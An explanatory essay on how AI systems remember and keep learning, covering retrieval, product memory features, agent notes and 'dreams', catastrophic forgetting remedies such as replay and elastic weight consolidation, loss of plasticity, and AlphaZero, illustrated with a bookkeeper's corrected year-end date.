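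Mythos 5 did well on an easier form of GraphWalks, scoring 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to find the points that link directly to a given one. It has trouble when it must chain many lookups together. Finding the year-end date takes a single lookup, and a model this good would probably get it right. Tracing an error through a year of ledger entries looks more like the harder form.

Smaller models score much lower. On the same eight-request test at only 128,000 tokens, Google DeepMind reports 66.4% for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 and less than 20% for the smallest model in the family. It is unclear whether the local layers cause these low scores, because there is no version of Gemma 4 without them to compare.

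### Retrieval

Retrieval keeps text outside the context window and fetches only what a request seems to need. Typically, software cuts documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, then copies the passages with the closest numbers into the window. The documents stay unaltered in a database, whose maintainers choose what it contains.

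The model can use the correction on Friday only if Monday's conversation is in the database. Even then, the search can miss it. When the bookkeeper asks for a letter to the client about the annual accounts, the closest matches are last year's letters on the same subject, all of which say December. Monday's remark about March was nine words long and didn't mention letters, so the search doesn't return it, and nothing in the context window shows that anything is missing.

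Retrieved passages also tend to be unordered, which is a problem when a later statement should replace an earlier one. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, tried to fix this for a frozen model with eight billion weights. They stored events as points in a graph and joined them with dated links for "before", "after" and "at about the same time". To answer a question, the software finds the events that best match the question, follows the links to nearby events, and ranks the results by how well connected each event is and how often it came up. On tests of reasoning about time, the system ordered events about 5% more accurately than plain retrieval. It also reduced forgetting by about 7% compared with training the model on the new material.

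Those are small gains for a fairly elaborate system, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it used three tests or four. One might have expected a much larger advantage in the second figure, because a model whose weights never change can't lose what it learned in training. The graph can still lose information, though, because the software deletes old events and events with few links to keep it manageable. A correction that the bookkeeper made once, in passing, is the kind of event that would have few links.

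Ordinary retrieval only reads stored information. Hou and colleagues describe a shift towards memory systems that also save new information, so that what happens in one session is available in the next. Most of the products below are of this newer kind.

### Memories about the user

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of how the feature developed, explains that the model wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as the word "remember". A bookkeeper who typed "remember that this client's year ends in March" would probably have got a correct letter on Friday, but one who only corrected an earlier draft might well not have.

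The notes also became outdated because nothing in the old system revised them. For example, a note that someone is travelling to Singapore in July would be false in August. Notes could also contradict one another, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement that the technology news site Thurrott reproduces.

In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a background process called dreaming, which goes through past conversations and writes memories without needing an instruction. A much-revised version, released in June 2026, keeps a summary of the user and updates it as time passes, so that "going to Singapore" becomes "went to Singapore". OpenAI reports that in its own tests, ChatGPT got better at carrying facts into later conversations, following preferences such as a vegetarian diet, and allowing for the passage of time. The company began offering the feature to free users only after cutting the computing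 needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

The bookkeeper no longer has to say "remember", but has less control over what ChatGPT keeps. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the help page for the feature, warns that ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail, that the visible summary may leave things out, and that ChatGPT doesn't search past conversations for every reply. The year-end would very likely be in the summary if the bookkeeper had one client, but it might not be if there were 80. If it were left out, the letter would depend on whether ChatGPT searched the old conversations.

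Google's Personal Intelligence, which Hassabis called "baby steps", draws on what a person already has in Google's products, such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, explains that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed the million-token context window by orders of magnitude. Google handles this with "context packing", which selects the relevant data for each request and puts it in the window. When asked for restaurants near a hotel on a coming trip, Gemini searches recent emails for the booking and past restaurant reservations for the user's tastes. The personal data stay where they were, and the model selects from them again for the next request.

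Venkatachary is unusually open about the system's faults, several of which would worry a bookkeeper. The model may attribute one person's preferences to another, which in an office could mean giving one client another client's year-end. It also mixes up dates, sometimes retrieves only part of the relevant information, and overlooks corrections. For example, a user says "I don't usually eat steak", and a week later the model suggests a steakhouse. This is almost exactly the problem of the Monday correction, and it occurs even though the system has a million-token window and Google's search technology. Venkatachary says that this often happens when the request is ambiguous, so a blunter correction might be more likely to work.

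The bookkeeper couldn't use Personal Intelligence for work anyway, because Google limits it to personal accounts. Its connections to other apps are off until the user turns them on, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*.

### Notes that agents write for themselves

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Agents can keep notes in ordinary files, deciding what to write down and rereading the files in later sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service that works this way. Several agents can share one set of files, with different permissions. A firm might have a common set that agents can only read, and a separate set for each user that they can also change.

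If the bookkeeper's agent writes "year ends in March" in the client's file, the correction should still be there on Friday and long afterwards. But the file is in the bookkeeper's own store, so a colleague's agent would keep writing December until somebody added the correction to the shared store.

Evidence that such notes help comes mostly from people selling or buying them. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, told Anthropic that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97% and costs by 27%, but there is no description of the tasks or of how the errors were counted. If the agents had been making the same few mistakes every day, a short list of warnings could have produced that reduction in errors without much learning in any deeper sense.

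Anthropic had two of its models play the card game *Slay the Spire* with and without access to files for notes. The player builds a deck over a long series of fights. The notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Claude Opus 4.8's. Anthropic doesn't give the scores, so the improvement could be three times a small number. Still, the result suggests that the value of notes depends heavily on the model using them. A better model may write more useful notes, make better use of them, or both. This counts against the idea that the benefit of notes has a fixed limit that developers have already reached.

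Notes can also hold methods. Hou and colleagues describe agents that build libraries of skills they can reuse and combine. Some of what the bookkeeper's trainee learns would fit in such a file. For example, swapping two neighbouring digits in an entry always produces an error that is a multiple of nine, so a discrepancy of 270 is a reason to look for swapped digits. An agent could read that once and apply it to any ledger. It is harder to write down why an experienced bookkeeper looks at one supplier's invoices first. Patel's saxophone teacher had the same trouble. The *Slay the Spire* result shows that a better reader gets more of a skill from written notes, but it doesn't settle how much of a skill notes can convey.

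### Summaries and dreams

A long task can fill the context window before it is finished. The usual solution is compaction, in which the model summarises the session so far and carries on with the summary in place of the full text. The summary is stored in the window, the model decides what to include, and the details it leaves out are no longer available.

Suppose the bookkeeper spends all Monday on letters to 30 clients. By the afternoon the window is full, and the summary reads: "Drafted letters to 30 clients; corrected dates where requested." The summary is accurate but useless, because it leaves out the word "March". Repeated summarizing makes such losses more likely. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance that the detail survived ten summaries in a row would be only about 35%.

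OpenAI acknowledged this weakness when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It said that in long programming sessions, each compaction could leave out why a fix had failed or how a component behaved. It introduced an experimental replacement in Codex, its programming tool, that lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. The model can then still find a requirement that is missing from its notes. This amounts to adding retrieval to summaries, and the model still has to realise that there is something to search for.

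According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, an agent's memory gathers duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries over many sessions because the agent adds each note without reviewing the rest. A dream is a separate job that cleans up the memory. It reads the existing memory and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds any patterns it finds. This takes from a few minutes to a few hours. A developer can give the job general guidance, such as to focus on a team's preferences, but instructions to change a particular line usually have no effect.

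SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) dates the launch to 6 May, a week after Tan's remark about dream cycles. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that dreams can pick up patterns no single agent would notice, such as a mistake that many agents make. The legal AI company Harvey reported that, in its own tests, its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. The starting rate isn't given, so this could be a rise from 15% to 90% or from 1% to 6%.

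Dreams could help the bookkeeper a lot. If the memory has December in one place and March in another, a dream should keep March because it came later. It could also recover a correction that the agent failed to write down on Monday, as long as that session's transcript is among the 100. But the latest value isn't always the right one. If the bookkeeper mentions on Wednesday that the client's *parent company* closes its books in December, a careless merge could restore the old mistake with a more recent date.

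Despite its name, dreaming does not change the model's weights. It turns one set of files into another, which the model later reads.

### New versions

Companies do change the weights, but only between releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with training data that ended in January. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with knowledge up to June, according to the reseller CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1*. If the tax authority changed a filing deadline in March, Fable 5 could not have learned it in training, but Fable 5.1 probably did. Until Fable 5.1 was released, the bookkeeper's assistant would have had to look the deadline up.

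Training a new model is the only substitute that puts new knowledge in the model itself, as Hassabis wants. The company decides what to include, and the knowledge reaches every user. This works for public facts and for skills the company has thought to train, but it is slow. OpenAI's page on GPT-6 Astra gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, four months before the model's release. The same page lists fine-tuning as unsupported, so customers can't train the model further on their own examples.

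In a loose sense, an AI company learns from its users even though the copy of the model they are using does not. OpenAI may use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches this off, but by default it does not use those from business accounts. Venkatachary says that Google does not train Gemini directly on a user's inbox, but does train on prompts and replies, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce a reply.

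So the sentence about March could in principle end up in a later training set. But it would be one sentence among trillions of tokens, so the model couldn't be relied on to learn it, and the client probably wouldn't want it there. Companies also have other reasons not to change the weights between releases, including the cost of testing every change.

### The case for keeping memory outside the model

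Duct tape can be the right tool, and these methods have a better defence than the name suggests.

They are improving fast. Astra's predecessor failed more than a quarter of the time on the longest MRCR inputs, and Astra fails less than 4% of the time. In-context learning also involves more than looking things up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI ran Astra with two changed settings, which it says were not specific to the benchmark. In these games, a model with fixed weights acquires something very like a skill within a single context window.

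This weakens Hassabis's complaint about lookup, at least for text and for users willing to pay, but it doesn't address his point about storing everything. A model that has worked out the rules of a game still has to save them to a file before its context window is cleared, or work them out again the next day.

External memory is also easy to inspect. The bookkeeper can open a note and see that it says March. Anthropic's service records which agent and session produced each entry, and lets a developer return to an earlier version or remove text from the history. ChatGPT can list the past conversations and files that contributed to a reply, although the list may be incomplete. If Friday's letter is wrong, the bookkeeper may be able to tell from these records whether the software never stored the correction, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it but didn't use it.

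Mistakes are mostly reversible too. A dream normally writes its results to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Anthropic also offers a setting that overwrites the existing store, which removes this simple way to undo a mistake.

To remove a fact completely from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the conversation it came from, any file that contains it, and its entry in the summary, and then disconnect any linked app that holds it. OpenAI may keep logs of a deleted memory for up to 30 days. This is a nuisance, but the user can find everything that needs to be deleted, whereas a model's weights contain no separate entry for the fact that anyone could open and correct.

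## Why new training damages what a network already knows

The same weights in a neural network contribute to its answers about filing deadlines, French verbs and chess openings, because the network has no separate entry for each fact. If training changes a weight to improve one answer, it can alter the others.

### How a network learns

Gradient descent trains a network by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For each weight, the training software calculates how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient. The software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, with larger adjustments for weights that have more effect, and repeats the process with the next examples.

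The gradient depends only on the current training examples. If none of them involves an older task, the gradient doesn't account for lost performance on that task.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the consequences in their 1989 paper *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. They taught a small network the addition facts that involve the number one, such as 4 + 1, and then those that involve two. As the network learned the second set, it stopped getting the first set right. Researchers now call this loss of earlier abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting.

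### Two tasks and two weights

The problem appears even in a model with two weights. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and both weights start at 1.

- Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. The model already outputs 1 + 1 = 2, so it has solved this task.
- Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 3. The model outputs 1, which is too low by 2.

Training now continues on B alone, with a loss of ½(error)². The second input is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the output and its gradient is zero. Only w₁ changes, and it rises to 3. The weights are now (3, 1) and the model has solved B, but its output on A has gone from 2 to 4.

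The model had enough capacity for both tasks. The weights (3, −1) solve both, since the output is 3 on B and 3 − 1 = 2 on A. Training on B alone could not find these weights because the error on B does not depend on w₂, so w₂ never changed.

Replay, which mixes old examples into new training, can find weights that fit both A and B. Here the model trains on A and B together, with a step size of one half. A has no error at first, so the first step corrects only B's error and moves the weights to (2, 1). The output on A is now 3, too high by 1. In the next step, A's error lowers both weights by 0.5 and B's error raises w₁ by 0.5, so w₁ stays at 2 and w₂ falls to 0.5. With further steps, the weights converge to (3, −1).

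Replay also works in real language models. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers continued pretraining on new text for models with 405 million and 10 billion weights. The researchers mixed in a small amount of the old text and adjusted the size of the training steps, which kept the damage to earlier performance close to negligible. DeepMind has also used replay in its game-playing programs.

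### Protecting the important weights

Replay requires keeping the old data. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues objected that the amount to store and replay would grow with the number of tasks, and they looked for a method that worked without replay. Hassabis was one of the 14 authors. They called the lack of algorithms for continual learning "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence", so his view in January 2026 was at least nine years old.

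Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how important each weight is to task A and then makes the important ones harder to move. While the network learns B, it minimises

total loss = (loss on B) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the value of weight i after training on A, and Fᵢ is the weight's estimated importance to A. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

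In the two-weight example, let each weight have an importance of 1 and let λ be 1. The total loss is then

½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The first term pulls w₁ towards 3 and the second pulls it equally strongly towards 1, so w₁ settles at 2. The third term keeps w₂ at 1.

| Training | Final weights | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
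| B alone | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| B with replay of A | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| B with elastic weight consolidation | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |

Elastic weight consolidation leaves an error of 1 on each task, and a different λ would not fix this. For any λ, w₂ stays at 1 and the two errors add up to 2. With λ = 3, for example, the error on A falls to 0.5 but the error on B rises to 1.5.

The method misses the joint solution because A depends only on the *sum* of the weights. Raising w₁ by 2 and lowering w₂ by 2 leaves A's output unchanged, but a penalty that treats the weights one by one charges for both moves. If the weights change by d₁ and d₂, the true loss on A is

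½(d₁ + d₂)² = ½d₁² + ½d₂² + d₁d₂

Elastic weight consolidation keeps the two squares and drops d₁d₂. For changes of +2 and −2, the squares together contribute 4 and d₁d₂ contributes −4, so the true loss is zero. With d₁d₂ included, the method would find (3, −1). But every pair of weights has such a term, and a model with eight billion weights has about 32 billion billion pairs.

The example is a hard case because both weights matter equally to A. The method does better in large networks, which usually have many weights that matter little to any given task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Networks trained in the ordinary way forgot the earlier tasks. When all weights were protected equally, they couldn't change enough to learn new tasks. Networks trained with elastic weight consolidation did well on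 both old and new tasks.

They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, giving each game at most one point, for human-level play. Agents without protection scored less than one point out of ten in total, while agents with it learned to play several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same title as the original, repeated the work on digits and again found much less forgetting, though learning on new tasks was slightly slower.

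### Measuring what one task does to another

To compare such methods, researchers need to measure how learning one task affects accuracy on the others. Many papers still use the measures that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). A network learns T tasks in order. R(i, j) is its accuracy on task j just after it finishes training on task i, and b(j) is its accuracy on task j with its random initial weights.

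**Backward transfer** is the average effect of later training on earlier tasks:

BWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1

**Forward transfer** is the average head start that earlier training gives on tasks still to come:

FWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)], for i from 2 to T

Suppose a network gets 90% on its first task, but only 60% after learning a second. Its backward transfer is −0.30, and a large negative value like this is called catastrophic forgetting. If the network got 15% on the second task before training on it, and a network with random weights gets 10%, its forward transfer is +0.05. Random weights are a poor baseline for a language model trained on trillions of tokens, so *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses the model's score before any update instead. Both measures are averages, so a gain on one task can hide a loss on another.

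Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also proposed gradient episodic memory, a method that stores some old examples. Before each update, it checks whether the change would raise the loss on those examples. If so, it replaces the update with the closest one that would not.

In the two-weight example with a step size of 0.05, A has no error at the start, so the first step is unrestricted and takes the weights to (1.1, 1). After that, raising w₁ alone would make A worse, so the method makes the closest change that doesn't, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount. The weights end up at (3, −0.9), where the output on A is 2.1. This is very near the joint solution that elastic weight consolidation misses.

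Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared the methods on 20 tasks in which a small network had to recognise handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle in each task. These are the results after five passes through each task's data:

| Method | Average accuracy at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43% | −0.40 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 61% | −0.11 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 89% | −0.02 |

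A network that trained on all 20 tasks shuffled together also reached 89%. The inventors of the winning method made the comparison themselves, and digits are an easy test. Still, the result agrees with the arithmetic above, because a few old examples contain information about how weights work together that a separate importance score for each weight leaves out.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that retained everything it had learned could still fail at continual learning if it lost its plasticity, the ability to keep learning new things. In the two-weight example, forgetting is the change in A's output from 2 to 4. Loss of plasticity would mean that training on B no longer brought w₁ to 3, or took far longer to do so.

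Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*. They trained image-recognition networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average, so falling accuracy on new tasks meant that the networks were learning less well. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

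The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. Its performance improved for about three million time steps and then collapsed, even though the floor and the task stayed the same. After 20 million steps, it failed at every attempt. Many units in the networks had become inactive or come to duplicate one another.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a little maintenance to each training step. (Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate the gradient.)

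1. Update the weights by gradient descent as usual.
2. Update a usefulness score for each unit. The score is a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer makes little use of it.
3. Exempt any unit that has had too few updates since its last reset, because a new unit needs time to become useful.
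4. Every so often, reset the least useful of the remaining units. It gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero, so it has no effect on the output until training gives it one.

Resets are rare, with about one every 200 updates in a 512-unit layer of one network. This was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in a test where the network gradually learned to recognise 100 kinds of object. Without resets, the same network ended the test 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch. But Dohare and colleagues kept the old images in the training data throughout to study plasticity separately from forgetting, so the result does not show that resets protect old knowledge.

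Later work has refined the idea and found limits to it. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) describes a method that partly resets every unit according to its usefulness, instead of completely resetting a few. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, try to prevent units from becoming useless. Their software tracks how often each unit is active, because a unit that never responds contributes nothing and one that always responds can't distinguish one input from another. After each batch of examples, it slightly adjusts each unit's threshold so that the unit stays active about half the time.

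This did better than continual backpropagation on both of the image tests that Dohare and colleagues had used, but the gain on the test with pairs of objects was only about one percentage point when the network already had two standard stabilising techniques. Robine and colleagues also question a common explanation, which Dohare and colleagues had supported, that links loss of plasticity to growing weights. In the newer experiments on the 100 kinds of object, the networks with the most inactive units had the smallest weights.

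More plasticity doesn't always help. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation generally did not improve on the underlying method in a set of simulated robot tasks, and concludes that the bottleneck there was keeping old knowledge.

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding token embeddings. The researchers trained the models on eight languages in rotation, five billion tokens at a time. After each full round, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it.

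Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, but a tenfold increase in size delayed the decline by a factor of about 6.7. Extending this trend, the researchers predict that a model with seven billion weights would begin to decline after about nine trillion tokens. By the same formula, Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, would begin to decline after about 30 trillion, more than five times the amount used in its main pretraining stage. That estimate is uncertain because the trend comes from models a hundredth of the size. The measured effect was also fairly small, and the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese before they got worse.

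Loss of plasticity therefore seems to be a problem for models that train for a very long time, whereas forgetting can ruin a model in a single round of updates.

### What language models forget

In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-weight model from the Qwen family on four mathematical subjects in turn, starting with algebra. The model's score on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems, fell from 63% to less than 8%. Its average score on the four subjects also fell, from about 26% to 20%.

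They reduced the damage by adding a general procedure to each training problem, such as "isolate the variable, solve, and verify the result", to connect new material to methods the model already uses. Average forgetting on the earlier subjects fell from 42 percentage points to 7. But the final average across the four subjects was only 25%, slightly below where the model had started, so for this model the procedure mostly prevented harm. A similar-sized Llama model forgot much less under ordinary training, and its average across the four subjects rose, which suggests that the severity of forgetting depends heavily on the model.

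The type of training also affects how much a network forgets. When Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the same Qwen model three tasks for agents, its GSM8K score did not change. The tasks were different, so this is not a clean comparison. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with training on worked examples, using the same science questions for both. Reinforcement learning taught the model more slowly but preserved more of its internal circuits.

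#### Damage to words that the new text does not use

In October, *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting to the network's output embeddings. An output embedding is a row of weights, and a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, the model compares its summary of the text so far with each row and turns the scores into probabilities. Training then raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others.

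If a developer trains an English-speaking model on Korean text, the English token "deadline" is never the correct next token, so every training step pushes its score down. Each push is tiny because the model already assigns "deadline" a low probability, but the pushes all go in much the same direction.

These tiny pushes add up because of Adam, a widely used method for setting the size of each training step. Leaving out a separate term that shrinks weights, Adam changes a weight by

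step = η · m / (s + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, and s is a measure of the gradient's usual size. The small constant ε normally only prevents division by zero. If a gradient always points the same way, m and s are nearly equal in size, so the weight moves by almost the full learning rate however small the gradient is. For a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the step is 83% of full size. With ε at 10⁻⁴, it is only 0.05%.

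Han and colleagues first tested whether these rows cause the forgetting. They froze one group of weights at its original values, trained the rest of the model on Korean, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting English and computer code. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five stable settings, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the corresponding input weights made almost no difference.

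They then raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone. This removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations, with models of up to 12 billion weights, and did not reduce how much the models learned on average. The researchers excluded an eighth model, the smallest, from that range because it was unstable at its best learning rate. One of the seven also gave inconsistent results when they repeated the test. In two of six runs, the change prevented little forgetting and the model learned less Korean.

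This is an impressive result for such a small change, and it doesn't require any old data. Adding a little replay raised the reduction in forgetting to almost 80% in one model. But the bookkeeper's new filing deadline would be written in ordinary English. When Han and colleagues trained three models on English instructions, which contain few unfamiliar words, their change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Most of the damage in these cases was deeper in the network, in weights that also store the new learning, and keeping those weights fixed can prevent the model from learning.

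#### Lost or only hidden

A model that stops giving a correct answer may still contain the knowledge behind it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models that first learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that lacked some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representations of the rules broke down only after much longer training.

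*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that a model's recall of old facts can collapse early in training on new ones and later recover without further practice on the old facts. In the paper's experiments on OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, removing a single dominant direction from each weight update prevented much of the collapse. When the model trained this way knew 34% of the new facts, it recalled 88% of the old ones, compared with 73% for the normally trained model at the same stage.

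A developer who tests a model in the middle of an update might therefore overestimate the permanent damage. But the damage is not always easy to undo. When Han and colleagues tried to repair the output embeddings *after* training on Korean, they recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost. During training, the output embeddings had also changed in ways that partly protected the old abilities, and a later repair either erases these changes or makes them useless.

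*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds that, among facts a model already gets right, those about well-connected subjects are more likely to be damaged when training changes something related, even though one might expect obscure facts to be more fragile. Correcting one filing deadline could therefore damage what the model knows about the tax authority. Replaying a small set of popular facts reduced the forgetting, so a developer may not need to replay everything.

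### Old facts that will not give way

The bookkeeper's assistant also has to unlearn the old deadline. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls the failure to do this "catastrophic memorizing". Training the assistant on one sentence about the new date may correct its answer to a similarly worded question, but it may still give the old date when the question is worded differently.

*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) measures how often this happens. After a single update with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights, a model with four billion weights still gave the outdated answer to almost 10% of reworded questions on one test. After a series of updates, the figure in a separate test was 17%. The paper's method reduced these figures to about 1% and 8%.

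Remedies for forgetting can make it harder for a network to replace outdated knowledge. Suppose the correct answer to task A changes from 2 to 4. Elastic weight consolidation, with the same settings as before, still pulls both weights toward their old values, so the output settles at about 3.3. With replay, if half of the training examples give the old target of 2 and half give the new target of 4, the model settles on 3.

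A method can also learn new facts poorly while losing old ones. In the Wikipedia test from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, one of the methods did poorly on changed facts, and its score on unchanged facts also fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1.

A developer would therefore have to remove or correct whatever is no longer true before replaying old material. If a filing deadline changed, for example, the developer might have to find every guide, news article and forum post in the training data that gives the old deadline, while keeping the many pages that mention the same date for a different reason.

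## What AlphaZero and the brain suggest

Hassabis finds "clues" to continual learning in AlphaZero and the brain, both of which are changed by what they learn. In January he pointed Kantrowitz to AlphaZero and related systems, and in April he told Tan about the hippocampus. In Y Combinator's recording, he says the brain integrates new knowledge "gracefully" into what it already knows, partly by replaying important episodes during sleep.

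### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a value *v*, its prediction of the result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a training loop that starts from random weights:

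1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. They favour moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried.
2. **Play.** The program picks a move at random, with the moves that the search visited most often being the likeliest. It plays both sides.
3. **Score.** When the game ends, the rules give a result *z* of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
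4. **Train.** Gradient descent moves *p* towards π, the share of visits that each move received in the search, and moves *v* towards *z*.
5. **Repeat.** The next games use the updated network.

The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves and the last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the search visits the first 200 times and the second 600 times. Then π is 0.25 and 0.75, and training makes the network favour the second move. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player went on to win, training also raises the prediction towards 1.

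The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network picks on its own. Training puts some of that improvement into the network's weights, which makes the next search better. Search still matters after training. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that used much the same loop for Go alone, reached 5,185 points on the Elo rating scale with search and 3,055 without it. On that scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

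DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 newer ones to train the network. It then played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60, 0, 40 |

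A person who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million.

### What AlphaGo Zero started with

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AlphaGo Zero "also learned on top of the knowledge it already had", which would make it a good model for a system that keeps learning after its initial training, but the research paper does not describe this. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports two training runs, of three days and about 40 days, and both began with completely random behaviour. The longer run did not continue from the shorter run's network, although the researchers used that network to tune the search settings. DeepMind (2017) also said publicly that the program started from "completely random play".

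Hassabis may have meant only that each version within a run built on the one before, which is true of almost any training. His description fits another program, AlphaGo Master, much better. Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-designed features, so its human starting point may not explain the defeat.

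The difference matters because Hassabis wants to combine these methods with foundation models, which start with an enormous amount of human knowledge. Although AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a program can do without such knowledge, it doesn't show that a program can add to that knowledge without damaging it.

### Whether this is continual learning

AlphaZero has some features of continual learning. Training continually updates a single network, and the games it learns from change as it gets stronger. AlphaGo Zero's training games changed in the same way, and Silver and colleagues saw no catastrophic forgetting. They used a form of replay, training on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. At the average rate of the three-day run, that was about seven hours of play.

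But neither program faced the hardest part of the problem. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, so no network had to learn shogi without forgetting chess. AlphaZero's weights were also fixed before it played any opponent other than itself, so it learned nothing from the eight games it lost to Elmo.

AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator, since its search used the exact rules to work out what each move would lead to. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell introduced, Hassabis added that games suit learning systems because they allow practice "many times in a safe scenario" and have clear objectives.

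An assistant learning from real clients would have none of AlphaZero's advantages. It can't write 44 million letters to find out which ones work. Nobody scores a letter as a win or a loss, and a client who doesn't complain may not have read it. Its mistakes also aren't harmless like blunders in self-play, since missing a filing deadline, for example, can lead to a fine.

Some of the bookkeeper's work is more like a game. A developer could plant errors in millions of made-up ledgers and let a model practise finding them, with a program to check its answers. But however much it practised, the model wouldn't learn that a particular client's financial year ends in March. AlphaZero works out the consequences of rules it already has, and the year-end doesn't follow from anything the assistant knows. AlphaZero is therefore mostly a clue to how a model could acquire skills, and much less help with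 learning new facts or remembering a user.

### A fast memory that teaches a slow one

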